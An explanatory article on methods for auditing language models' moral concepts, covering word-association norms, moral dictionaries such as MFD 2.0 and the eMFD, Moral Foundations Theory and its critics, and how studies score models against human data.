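# Auditing how language models represent moral concepts with word associations, semantic differentials and moral dictionaries

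## What it means to audit a model's moral concepts

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Auditing a model's moral concepts means measuring which other words it links to words like "cruelty", "loyalty" and "abortion", how closely it ties them to good or bad, and how far the pattern resembles the one researchers find in people. The methods come from psychology, where researchers have used them on people for decades. Most work applying them to the moral vocabulary of large language models dates from 2024 or later. Most published results are for small open models (ones that anyone may download and run) from 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

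### What a word refers to and what it calls to mind

People on opposite sides of the political argument over abortion can agree that the word refers to the ending of a pregnancy, but they may still think of very different things when they hear it. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with two lists of responses to "abortion": "pregnancy, choice, right" and "baby, death, sad". The lists suggest different attitudes to abortion, although neither contains a definition or a stated opinion.

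Psychologists call a person's store of such links the mental lexicon, and usually picture it as a network of words, with heavier lines between words that people connect more often. Its contents differ a good deal from those of a printed dictionary. In the data Xiang and colleagues used, English speakers' most common responses to "prejudice" were pride, racism, black and race. "Pride" presumably comes from the title of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and is unrelated to what prejudice is. "Black" and "race" point to one form of prejudice that is prominent in the countries where most of the participants lived. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, most often gave bias, racism, discrimination and bigotry, which are closer to synonyms of "prejudice".

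Xiang and colleagues sensibly put "mental lexicon" in quotation marks when they apply the phrase to a model. Researchers can run the same procedure on a person and a model and compare the results without settling whether the model has a mental lexicon like a person's.

### How a language model handles a word

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. "Church" will usually be one token, while a rarer word may take two or three. The model stores a list of numbers called an embedding for each token in its vocabulary. In a small model from 2024, each list has a few thousand numbers. Training adjusts these lists so that tokens with similar uses tend to get similar numbers. If we treat each list as the coordinates of a point, "cruel" should be closer to "brutal" than to "purple".

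The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers using the surrounding text. The numbers a layer produces for a particular text are called its activations. "Right" starts with the same embedding in "turn right" and "the right to life", but its activations soon differ because the layers mix in information from the neighbouring words.

At the end of the stack every token in the vocabulary receives a score for how well it would continue the text. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. With *z<sub>i</sub>* for the score of token *i*, and *T* for a setting called the sampling temperature, the probability of token *i* is

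*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to "prejudice": "bias", with a score of 2, and "pride", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model will answer "bias" about 73 times in 100. At 2.1 the figure falls to about 62, and at 0.01 the answer is "bias" practically every time. Xiang and colleagues chose 2.1 after a trial in which raising the temperature brought the variety of Llama's responses closer to that of people's. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran their models at 0.01, which makes the output almost repeatable. So when a study reports how often a model links two words, the number depends partly on the temperature the researchers chose, a setting that has no equivalent for human participants.

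Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good answers, and usually on people's ratings of its answers as well. Together, these steps are loosely called instruction tuning, and they turn the base model into an assistant. Developers largely shape how the assistant handles sensitive moral subjects at this stage. This is a good reason to compare models before and after instruction tuning, as Yu and colleagues did with seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

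### Judgements, associations and internal representations

The most direct way to audit a model's moral concepts is to ask it for moral judgements. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short scenes of misbehaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average rated cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty as more wrong, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less wrong. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models' ratings differed more from the American average. However, the newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on few questions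 and a single human sample.

In a word-association audit, researchers infer a model's moral concepts from the words it associates with a cue, without asking it for a judgement. Xiang and colleagues gave Llama the instructions that human participants had received earlier, including "Just give the first three words that come to mind", followed by a single cue word. They repeated this 100 times for each of about 12,000 cues. They then calculated how closely each cue was connected, through the responses, to words of known moral standing.

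Other researchers study a model's activations instead of its output. Yu and colleagues fed their models short scenarios, each built around one kind of moral violation, and recorded the activations at every layer. They then subtracted the average activations for the contrasting scenarios from the average for one kind of violation, such as cruelty. The result is a semantic direction, a line in the model's internal space that runs from one sort of content towards another. The team could then measure how far along that line a new text, such as a Reddit post, fell.

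The word "association" can mislead here, because researchers use it for two different measurements. According to *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024), studies of people usually collect responses to cue words, while studies of bias in language models have mostly measured how close words lie in the embedding space. The two can give different pictures. Xiang and colleagues took the nearest neighbours of each cue in Word2Vec, an embedding model from 2013, and found that they matched people's responses noticeably less well than Llama's responses did. (Word2Vec is also a much older and simpler system than Llama, so the method of measurement may not account for the whole gap.)

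A result about one of these objects does not necessarily hold for another. Ratings and associations are both output, so the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the instruction tuning can affect both. In Xiang and colleagues' word association test, the model responds to a prompt that casts it as a player in a word game. They present the test as a way to measure how models "internally organize and relate concepts", which they have to infer from the responses. Researchers who read the activations avoid that inference, but they may find a direction that plays no part in the model's answers. Yu and colleagues tested for this by adding the direction to the activations while the model was running, and they report that its moral answers shifted in predictable ways.

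### Moral Foundations Theory

Comparing moral concepts requires a way to sort them, and most of these audits use Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 after reviewing evolutionary and anthropological work on morality. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) compare morality to taste. Cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to please tongues with the same five kinds of receptor. The researchers argue that people are similarly born prepared to learn a few kinds of moral concern, and that each culture builds its own morality on these. The original list has five of these concerns, each with virtues and an opposing vice. The examples of violations below come from the scenes Kirgis used.

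| Foundation | Virtues | Vice | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness, caring | Harm | A teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | Justice, trustworthiness | Cheating | A student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty | Patriotism, self-sacrifice | Betrayal | An employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year |
| Authority | Obedience, deference | Subversion | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders |
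| Sanctity (or purity) | Chastity, piety, cleanliness | Degradation | A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it |

Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three hold groups together. Psychologists call the two clusters "individualizing" and "binding". In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing cluster, and conservatives score higher on the binding cluster.

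The theory is descriptive. Graham and colleagues say they are not trying to establish who is morally right, and a high loyalty score does not make a model better or worse. The labels "virtue" and "vice" still require care, because obedience, as Graham and colleagues note, counts as a virtue among American social conservatives but as neutral, or even a vice, among social liberals. An audit that treats "obedience" as a positive word therefore adopts one group's view.

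The theory also helps explain the appeal of word association. Graham and colleagues hold that moral evaluation is mostly fast, automatic and associative, and that people reason afterwards, largely to defend their verdict. If so, the first words that come to someone's mind may reveal that person's morality. The argument does not transfer easily to a language model, which never faced problems such as raising children or avoiding infected meat. Yu and colleagues justify using the theory on models partly because people express the five concerns systematically in language, and models learn from language.

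In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to revise the list, splitting fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns reward according to merit or contribution. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a description of the societies that supply most participants in psychology experiments.) If two colleagues share a bonus and one of them did most of the work, equality favours an even split, while proportionality favours a larger share for the one who did more. A person may care a great deal about both, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. Xiang and colleagues kept the older list of five so that they could use existing word lists and compare their results with earlier work. As a result, readers cannot tell from a single fairness score which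 of the two ideas a model's associations resemble.

Critics dispute the foundations themselves as well as their number. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, reviewed three decades of papers and found about nine different understandings of purity, from respecting God to avoiding disgusting food. They argue that these understandings have only one thing in common, which is that none involves obvious harm to another person. On their account, all moral judgement rests on perceived harm, and cultures differ over what is harmful and to whom. They discuss Brahmins in India who condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. The Brahmins believed that the meal would block the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, harming him, although they also spoke of pollution, as they would if the rule were about purity. Gray and Pratt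 (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, extend the argument to moral differences in general. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report from twelve studies that people's assumptions about who is vulnerable usually explain the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the foundations do.

Atari and colleagues also describe a study of 27 countries in which a short form of the original questionnaire lacked measurement equivalence, so the same score could mean different things in different groups. Their revised questionnaire did better. Graham and colleagues had predicted from the start that their list of foundations would need changes. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* takes the moderate position that the evidence supports real distinctions between norms about harm, fairness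 and loyalty but does not fully support five or six foundations.

Language models are unlikely to settle the dispute over whether morality has several bases, because a model trained on text could learn a separate vocabulary for each foundation whichever side is right. Yu and colleagues found separate directions for the five foundations inside their models and count this as support for the view that morality has several bases. But Gray and colleagues accept that purity is a distinct theme in moral talk and deny only that a distinct mental mechanism lies behind it. It is therefore safer for an audit to treat the foundations as a convenient way of sorting moral language.

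### Three families of tools

Several teams have had models fill in the questionnaires that psychologists built on this theory. Others looked for a different method because the questionnaires appear in the models' training text, so a model may only be repeating approved answers, and because the answers change with the wording of the question.

Researchers turned to three older kinds of tools. In free association, a participant sees a cue word and gives the first words that come to mind. With a semantic differential, the participant rates a word on scales between two opposites, such as kind and cruel. Moral dictionaries list words that researchers or volunteers have marked as signs of a particular moral concern. Studies often combine these tools, because a network of word associations has no moral scores until someone scores a few of its words. Xiang and colleagues took those initial scores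 from a moral dictionary.

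## Dictionaries of moral words

Psychologists made the first moral dictionaries so that they could study more text than anyone could read. Software counts how often the words listed for each moral concern appear in a speech or article, and researchers take a high count as a sign that the speaker or writer had that concern in mind. Researchers who audit language models have adopted three English dictionaries, all based on Moral Foundations Theory.

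### Expert lists and crowd annotations

Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt created the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), choosing the words themselves with the help of thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) was the first paper to use it, comparing the sermons of Unitarian and Baptist churches. The dictionary has 156 words and 168 word stems, according to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*. A stem such as "killer*" also covers "killers". Most entries are on the virtue or vice list of a single foundation. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* gives the examples of "compassion", a virtue of care, and "brutality", a vice of care.

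Jeremy Frimer and a team that included Graham and Haidt later described a larger version, MFD 2.0, in an unpublished manuscript. According to *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, two members of the team selected words, and the team then computed how typical each word was of its concept. The average list grew from about 32 words to about 210. These averages must be across ten lists, with virtues and vices counted separately, although descriptions of the dictionary often give them "per foundation". Xiang and colleagues count 2,041 words in all.

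The team tested the longer lists on essays. According to *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 (Free)*, a page by the software vendor Provalis Research, more than 1,000 people from 58 countries each wrote about 100 words on one of the ten virtues and vices. The team then checked whether words from the matching list made up a larger share of an essay than words from the other lists. On average, the new lists did better than the old ones. However, the essay writers did not rate individual words. A word scores 1 for a foundation if it belongs to the virtue, −1 if it belongs to the vice and 0 otherwise, so "kill" and "hurt" get the same score.

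The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) relies on ordinary readers instead of experts. Its developers recruited 854 people in the United States and gave them news articles from late 2016 and early 2017, from outlets as far apart as Breitbart and The Huffington Post. After some online training in the theory, each reader received one randomly chosen foundation per article and highlighted the passages that seemed to express it. The developers then computed a score for each word *w* and foundation *f*:

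score(*w*, *f*) = times readers looking for *f* highlighted *w* / times readers looking for *f* saw *w*

In the developers' example, readers looking for care see "kill" 500 times and highlight it 400 times, so its care score is 0.8. After dropping rare words, the developers had five such scores for each of 3,270 words.

These scores are easy to misread because readers marked whole passages rather than rating individual words. Every content word in a passage received credit, so a neutral word that often appears in reports of killings will get a care score. The developers noticed that words with high sanctity scores related to sexual violence, racism and exploitation, whereas MFD 2.0 lists "racism" as a fairness word.

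The eMFD also contains a second set of five numbers per word, which are used to represent virtue and vice. The program VADER rated the emotional tone of each highlighted passage from −1 to +1, and the developers averaged the ratings for every word. A "vice" score in the eMFD therefore means that the word tends to appear in passages with a negative tone, and no human judged whether the word names something wrong. Audits do not always use the same set of numbers. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, describe the eMFD values they used as probabilities, whereas Xiang and colleagues describe values from −1 to 1, which is the range of the tone scores.

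### Scoring one sentence by hand

The example sentence here is "The president will protect the community." *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets and methods for detecting moral content in text, lists 88 words that all three dictionaries share, including "president", "protect" and "community". The MFD 2.0 labels below are real, but the eMFD scores are round numbers invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

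| Word | MFD 2.0 label | eMFD care | eMFD fairness | eMFD loyalty | eMFD authority | eMFD sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president | authority | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| protect | care, authority | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| community | loyalty | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

With MFD 2.0, the usual score is the share of a text's words that appear on each list. Two of the six words belong to authority, one to care and one to loyalty, which gives 33%, 17% and 17%. Fairness and sanctity get zero. With the eMFD, the software averages the scores of the words it recognises. All five foundations get a nonzero score, and the gaps between them are smaller. The order of the foundations in this example depends on the invented numbers, but the spread does not, because a word in the eMFD can have a score for every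 foundation, while most words in MFD 2.0 have a label for only one. MFD 2.0 therefore gives a clearer result on a short text, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

Changing the sentence to "The president will not protect the community" leaves the eMFD averages unchanged, because the software ignores "not". The MFD 2.0 score for authority falls from 33% to 29%, but only because the sentence is longer, and "protect" still counts as a virtue.

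### Negation, irony and words with several uses

Missing a "not" can matter less when measuring moral relevance than when measuring moral polarity. A sentence about failing to protect people is still about care, so a measure of relevance may still be right, but a measure of polarity gets the sentence backwards. One labelled example from Chen and colleagues is a Reddit comment about a French political debate, in which Emmanuel Macron denies that a rival party's voters are evil and the commenter mimics an opponent's sarcastic reply. The comment is still labelled for sanctity because it raises the question of whether people are evil.

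Another of their examples shows a failure of relevance. In it, the writer argues that people have overreacted to a disease that is less deadly than they fear. The example has no moral label, but "disease" is on the sanctity list of all three dictionaries, so a word count would score it as showing a concern with purity. The method also cannot detect irony. If someone writes "The president will protect the community" to mock a president who has just fled, the score is the same as if the sentence were sincere.

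Ordinary words with a moral sense, such as "order", "fair" and "clean", also cause problems. They are on the shared list, and the software cannot distinguish an order to troops from a food order. The eMFD reduces this problem by giving a word a lower score if readers often passed over it, but the word has the same score in every context.

Institutional words such as "police" and "president" are authority words in MFD 2.0, so "The police arrived at noon" counts as moral language, and so does a complaint about police brutality. In both cases, the authority count shows that the text mentions an institution, but not whether the writer respects it, fears it or is only reporting an event.

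### Which dictionary words predict people's labels

Chen and colleagues' data show how well individual words do. For each foundation they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on tweets, news passages and Reddit comments that people had already labelled. The only input was which of that foundation's MFD 2.0 words occurred in the text. Training gives each word a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the predicted probability that people applied the label is

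*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*)))

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if word *i* occurs and 0 if it does not, and *b* sets the probability for a text with none of the words. For authority, *b* is −1.344, which gives 21%. "Police" has a weight of 0.197 and raises this to 24%. "President", at 0.109, raises it to 23%. Even "respect", the strongest authority word, reaches only 27%. For care, by contrast, "empathy" has a weight of 1.632 and lifts the probability from 30% to 68%. (Chen and colleagues tuned the training separately for each foundation, which may account for part of the difference.)

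So the institutional words predict human labels, but only weakly. Part of the Twitter data also consists of posts about Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter, where arguments about obeying the police were common, so the weight of "police" might be lower in recipes or sports reports.

Several words have negative weights for the moral concepts they are supposed to indicate. "Steal" has a weight of 1.395 for fairness but "stealing" has −0.285, although a dictionary counts them equally. On the sanctity list, "sacred" has 1.623 but "disease" has −0.468, and common swear words go as low as −0.590, presumably because people mostly swear for emphasis. "Traitor" strongly indicates loyalty (2.145) but has a slightly negative weight for authority (−0.113). Rarer words such as "matriarch" and "heresies" have weights close to zero, probably because few texts contained them, so these weights are weak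 evidence about whether the words belong in the dictionary.

A word that predicts a label well may also fail to help where the dictionary and a language model disagree. Chen and colleagues tried keeping only the words that were right more often than wrong in texts where MFD 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed. This removed "justice", despite its weight of 1.951 for fairness. GPT-4o-mini labelled the texts better than MFD 2.0 did, and none of three ways of adding dictionary words to it significantly improved the results. So even a small, dated language model is a better tool than a word count for deciding which moral concerns a text expresses. The dictionary's remaining advantages are that anyone can inspect it and that it gives the same answer every time.

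### Three jobs, and a risk of circularity

Researchers auditing a model can use a dictionary to score text the model has written, to supply seed words for a network of associations, or to check whether the network's scores are right.

Scoring generated text is the use closest to the dictionaries' original purpose, and it relies on the same questionable assumption that those who use more words from a foundation's list care more about that foundation. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a benchmark on moral reasoning about hate speech, cites a test of this assumption that compared people's use of MFD words with their answers to a moral questionnaire. The strength of the link varied by foundation, and some foundations showed no link. Wang and Inbar also report that the relation between ideology and moral language in American political speeches and party platforms was inconsistent and depended on which dictionary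 the researchers used. If the method cannot reliably identify politicians' moral concerns, a difference of a few percentage points between two chatbots deserves little weight.

When a dictionary supplies the seed words, every other score depends on its labels. Xiang and colleagues found 626 words of MFD 2.0 among their 12,000 cues, gave them their dictionary values and spread those values to the remaining cues. Any mistake in a seed's value spreads too. If "police" is labeled an authority virtue, some of that value will reach whatever people or models associate with the police.

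Xiang and colleagues used 277 words from the eMFD to tune the spreading procedure and about 1,900 others to test it. Ramezani and Xu had also treated the eMFD as the "ground truth" for single words, and had used 1,705 words from MFD 2.0 as their moral lexicon.

MFD 2.0 and the eMFD are not independent of each other. Both sort words by the same five foundations. The eMFD's annotators learned the theory before they began, and they annotated only articles that contained at least one word from the original MFD, which MFD 2.0 expands. A method that ignored word associations and copied the labels of MFD 2.0 would therefore still agree with the eMFD to some extent, but that agreement would be no evidence about anyone's mental lexicon.

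The overlap is only partial. When the eMFD's developers scored 1,985 further news articles with both dictionaries, the correlations between matching categories ranged from 0.16 for the vice of loyalty to 0.62 for the vice of care. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 means no linear relation.) Circularity is therefore a bigger concern for care than for loyalty.

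Xiang and colleagues sensibly subtracted each seed's starting value before the test. This removes the most obvious leak but perhaps not all of it, because some of the value that a seed sends to its neighbours in the network flows back to it and is not subtracted. Dropping the seeds from the test altogether would be stricter. Even then, a high correlation would show only that the network sorts words much as people trained in Moral Foundations Theory sort news passages, not that it captures people's morality.

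A more independent standard has to come from outside this family of dictionaries. Ramezani and Xu also compared their scores with answers to the World Values Survey, in which people around the world give their views on issues such as abortion. Those answers don't depend on a word list. Another candidate is the dictionary that Malik, Youk and colleagues present in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*. It is based on a rival theory, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Using it would avoid the shared theory but not the shared method, since the team collected its annotations on the same online platform as the eMFD's.

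### Asking a model about single words

Researchers can also skip the counting and ask a model directly whether a word names something immoral. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, did this in Chinese with roughly 500 words that a Chinese moral dictionary marks as negative. They asked each question in two forms, roughly "Is loud shouting moral?" and "Is not shouting loudly moral?" in English. They also built a scenario around each word and had the models choose between two actions. The four models they tested were already old in 2025.

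| Model | Words judged immoral | Same verdict under both questions | Same verdict for word and scenario | Same scenario choice in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 74% | 58% | 52% | 56% |
| Ernie-Bot-turbo | 69% | 53% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 85% | 68% | 68% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 84% | 77% | 89% |

Liu and colleagues read the first column as a measure of how well the models recognise moral words. It is a weak test because every word on the list was negative, so a model that answered "immoral" to everything would have scored 100%. The prompt may also have encouraged that answer. Models tended to reply that it depends on the circumstances, so the researchers added two worked examples to get a verdict. These were cutting in line and running a red light, and the sample answer to both was "immoral". GPT-3.5-turbo still hedged on loud shouting, which it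 called acceptable as a way to express emotion but wrong as a way to intimidate.

The consistency rates are more informative, although several factors can affect them. ChatGLM2-6B often changed its choice when given the same scenario again, so much of its inconsistency between the two questions may be random sampling variation. That explanation does not fit Ernie-Bot-turbo, which almost always repeated its choice but gave matching verdicts under the two questions only about half the time. The negated question is awkward, and a model may misread it, in which case the low rate reflects poor reading comprehension more than unstable moral views.

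Disagreement between the verdict on a word and the choice in a scenario is not necessarily a fault. The scenario for "sham marriage" concerned a divorced mother who could get free treatment for her seriously ill child only by marrying a foreigner for show. Someone might well call sham marriages immoral and still tell her to go ahead.

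## Free association, and how people's moral views are read from it

Free association is almost as old as experimental psychology. Francis Galton wrote about it in 1883 and Carl Jung in 1910. The simplest way to read people's moral views from their answers is to count how many are on a list of moral words.

### The English Small World of Words

Most of this research uses data from the Small World of Words, an online project that collects word associations in 20 languages (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026, *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*). About 90,000 volunteers took part in the English version between 2011 and 2018. Participants saw each cue above three empty boxes and typed the first three words that came to mind. The instructions were to respond to the cue and not to their own earlier answers. Participants who did not know the cue or could not think of another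 word clicked a button to move on. Each session had 14 to 18 cues.

The project's team then dropped participants who often typed whole phrases, gave the same answer to many cues or did not know most of the words. It kept 100 people for each cue, which allows up to 300 responses. According to *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), the final dataset has 83,864 participants, 12,218 cues and 3,684,600 responses. (The last figure is exactly 300 times the 12,282 cues that the team had before it merged spellings such as "odour" and "odor", so it apparently includes empty boxes.)

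Older collections usually asked for one response per cue. De Deyne and Storms (2008), in *Word associations*, explain that for cues such as "blood", one dominant answer ("red") keeps others from being recorded. In the English data, 85% of first responses to "brewery" were "beer". Asking for second and third responses can reveal weaker associations, but an earlier answer can influence a later one. For example, whether people gave "star" as their second response to "sun" depended on whether they had first answered "moon". The team found strong evidence of such chaining in about 1% of the combinations it checked.

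The participants were not representative of English speakers as a whole. About half spoke American English as their native language, 62% were women, and 81% of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) lists this Western slant as a limitation of comparing models with the data, along with the fact that people's associations change over time. Comparing a 2025 model with these participants means using answers given before the pandemic and before ChatGPT. Because each person saw few of the 12,000 cues, the data describe the associations of a population and cannot show how any one person's moral concepts are connected.

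### Association strength and split-half reliability

The association strength from a cue *c* to a response *r* is

strength(*c* → *r*) = number of times people gave *r* in response to *c* / number of all responses to *c*

If 40 out of 100 responses to "cigarette" are "smoke", the strength from "cigarette" to "smoke" is 0.40. The strength from "smoke" to "cigarette" may be much lower, because "smoke" also makes people think of fire and chimneys. Strengths based on first responses are not comparable with strengths based on all three responses, because the team counted a word only once per person and cue. Even if everyone gave "smoke" as one of their three responses, its strength would be only about 0.33.

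To find out how far such numbers depend on who happened to take part, researchers use split-half reliability. They divide the participants at random into two groups, calculate the strengths separately in each, and correlate the two sets. If *r* is the correlation between the halves, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the full sample, which has twice as many people:

reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

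A correlation of 0.80 between the halves implies a reliability of about 0.89. Researchers have obtained average reliabilities above 0.90 for the distribution of responses to a cue, but these figures mostly reflect the common responses. More than half of the distinct words in the English data occur only once, although together they make up 2.3% of responses. If one person in 100 answers "sin" to a cue, its strength is 0.01, and another 100 people might not give it at all.

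### How association differs from similarity, co-occurrence and reaction time

Two words can have a strong association without being similar in meaning, as "blood" and "red" do. Researchers can still estimate similarity from the same data by comparing everything people say in response to two cues. One common measure, which Aeschbach and colleagues use for German, is the cosine. With *p*(*r*|*a*) for the association strength from cue *a* to response *r*, it is

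similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ<sub>r</sub> *p*(*r*|*a*) *p*(*r*|*b*) / (√Σ<sub>r</sub> *p*(*r*|*a*)² × √Σ<sub>r</sub> *p*(*r*|*b*)²)

"Cigarette" and "cigar" would score high because both make people think of smoke and tobacco, even if nobody ever answered one with the other.

Association also differs from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in text. People write to inform others, so they leave out what everyone knows. Few writers mention that a banana is yellow, but "yellow" is an obvious response to "banana". Conversely, newspapers may often print "cigarettes" near "regulation" without making readers think of regulation when they see a cigarette.

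Psychologists also study associations through reaction times. In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort words by pressing one of two keys, and the researcher measures whether they are faster when, for example, words about smoking share a key with unpleasant words. In a priming experiment, the researcher measures whether people recognise "dog" faster after seeing "cat". These methods give people less opportunity to choose their answer than free association, where someone who thinks of an embarrassing word can type a different one. But reaction times can be very noisy. Heyman, Bruninx and colleagues (2018), in *The (un)reliability of item-level semantic priming effects*, found that priming had poor split-half reliability for individual word pairs. A free-association score and a reaction-time score for the same concept may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to morality.

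### The Moral Association Graph

Ramezani and Xu turned the English responses into moral scores with a method they call the Moral Association Graph. They take all the responses to a cue, mark the ones that are on their list of moral words from MFD 2.0, and calculate what share of the responses they have marked. If *A<sub>c,t</sub>* is the number of people who gave word *t* in response to cue *c*, *T*(*c*) the set of all responses to *c*, and *M* the list of moral words, the score is

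MAG(*c*) = Σ<sub>t ∈ T(c) ∩ M</sub> *A<sub>c,t</sub>* / Σ<sub>t ∈ T(c)</sub> *A<sub>c,t</sub>*

Here is the calculation for "cigarette" with one response from each of 100 people. The five moral words come from Ramezani and Xu's discussion of this cue, but the counts are invented.

| Response | People | On the moral list? |
|---|---|---|
| smoke | 40 | no |
| tobacco | 18 | no |
| nicotine | 10 | no |
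| ash | 8 | no |
| bad | 8 | yes |
| death | 6 | yes |
| gross | 5 | yes |
| disgusting | 3 | yes |
| killer | 2 | yes |

Moral words make up 24 of the 100 responses, so the score is 0.24. With so few responses, the standard error is about 0.04, so a difference between 0.24 and 0.20 could easily be chance.

The score measures how morally relevant a concept is, not whether people approve of it. "Charity" could score as high as "cigarette" if people responded with words such as "kindness". The score also depends heavily on which words the list counts as moral. Because "health" and "death" are both included, a society that regarded smoking as dangerous but nobody else's business could still give "cigarette" a high score. Ramezani and Xu justify accepting such words by citing research on moralization, the process by which something morally neutral becomes a moral issue. In that research, worries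 about health and feelings of disgust helped to explain why people came to condemn smoking. This makes "death" a plausible sign of a moral view, but plenty of people believe that smoking kills and do not think it is wrong.

A response may also reflect a view that the participant knows about but does not share. Someone who answers "sin" to "divorce" may believe that divorce is sinful, or may be thinking of a church they have left.

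### Finding the concepts behind a score

To study why people moralize a concept, Ramezani and Xu draw a second network for each cue. Its nodes are the responses, and a link between two responses shows how many people gave both. This is possible only because each participant could give three responses.

Suppose one person responds to "cigarette" with "wrong", "smell" and "nausea", and another with "smell", "lighter" and "ash". "Wrong" and "nausea" now have a link, while "wrong" and "lighter" do not, although both connect to "smell". The researchers then run a random walk, which is easiest to picture as someone wandering through the network. At each step the walker either follows a link, preferring heavier ones, or jumps back to a moral word. Words the walker visits often are close to the moral vocabulary. The formula is

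*p*<sup>(t+1)</sup> = β*Ãp*<sup>(t)</sup> + (1 − β)*m*

where *p*<sup>(t)</sup> holds the score of every word after *t* steps, and *Ã* holds the link weights, adjusted so that words with many links do not dominate. The list *m* is zero for ordinary words, and gives each moral word a value in proportion to the total weight of its links. The setting β, which Ramezani and Xu put at 0.5, controls how far the walk strays from the moral words.

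If "wrong" is the only moral word in the example, the scores settle at 0.57 for "wrong", 0.17 for "nausea", 0.14 for "smell" and 0.03 each for "lighter" and "ash". "Nausea" scores higher than "smell" because it links only to "wrong" and "smell", whereas "smell" also belongs to the second person's neutral description. Ramezani and Xu start the walk from words with high MAG scores, but they run it until the scores stop changing, and for any β below 1 the final scores are the same wherever the walk starts.

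In the real "cigarette" data, the top 25 words included "cancer", "unhealthy", "dirty", "stink", "evil" and "death", which fit the earlier research on health and disgust quite well. The list also included "smoke", "tobacco" and "cigar", which don't help explain anyone's moral view.

Nobody has a correct list of people's reasons, so Ramezani and Xu asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for words explaining why some people see each concept as a moral issue. Only 15% of the words from the random walk were on GPT-4's lists, and the walk found 10% of GPT-4's words. The nearest neighbours in Word2Vec scored 4% on both measures. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since "stink" gets no credit when GPT-4 lists "pollution". But GPT-4's explanations are also a questionable guide to people's actual reasons, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence. The walk is best used to find candidate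 reasons, which researchers could then ask participants about directly.

### Tests against surveys and a dictionary

The best evidence that the relevance scores reflect moral views comes from a comparison with the World Values Survey. Ramezani and Xu matched the survey's questions on ethical issues to cues in the English, Dutch and Rioplatense Spanish associations. They then compared the scores with the answers people gave between 2005 and 2022 in the United States, the Netherlands, and Argentina and Uruguay, where Rioplatense Spanish is spoken.

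In all four countries, the associations matched the survey better than every alternative except GPT-4. The alternatives included GPT-3.5, Word2Vec, a method using BERT (an earlier kind of language model), and a version of the Moral Association Graph with 626 emotion words in place of the moral ones. The emotion version's weaker performance suggests that moral associations are not just emotional ones, although its word list was much shorter and so would have caught fewer responses anyway.

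The comparison leaves out the direction of people's views. Ramezani and Xu converted the survey answers to a scale from 0, for an issue with no moral significance, to 1, for a highly moral one, so strong approval and strong condemnation count equally. Their description doesn't make clear whether they averaged the answers before removing the sign. If they did, an issue that divides a country evenly would look morally neutral. The survey also covers a couple of dozen ethical issues at most. The result supports the claim that people respond with more moral words to issues on which the public has firm moral views, but it does not establish that associations reveal what those views are.

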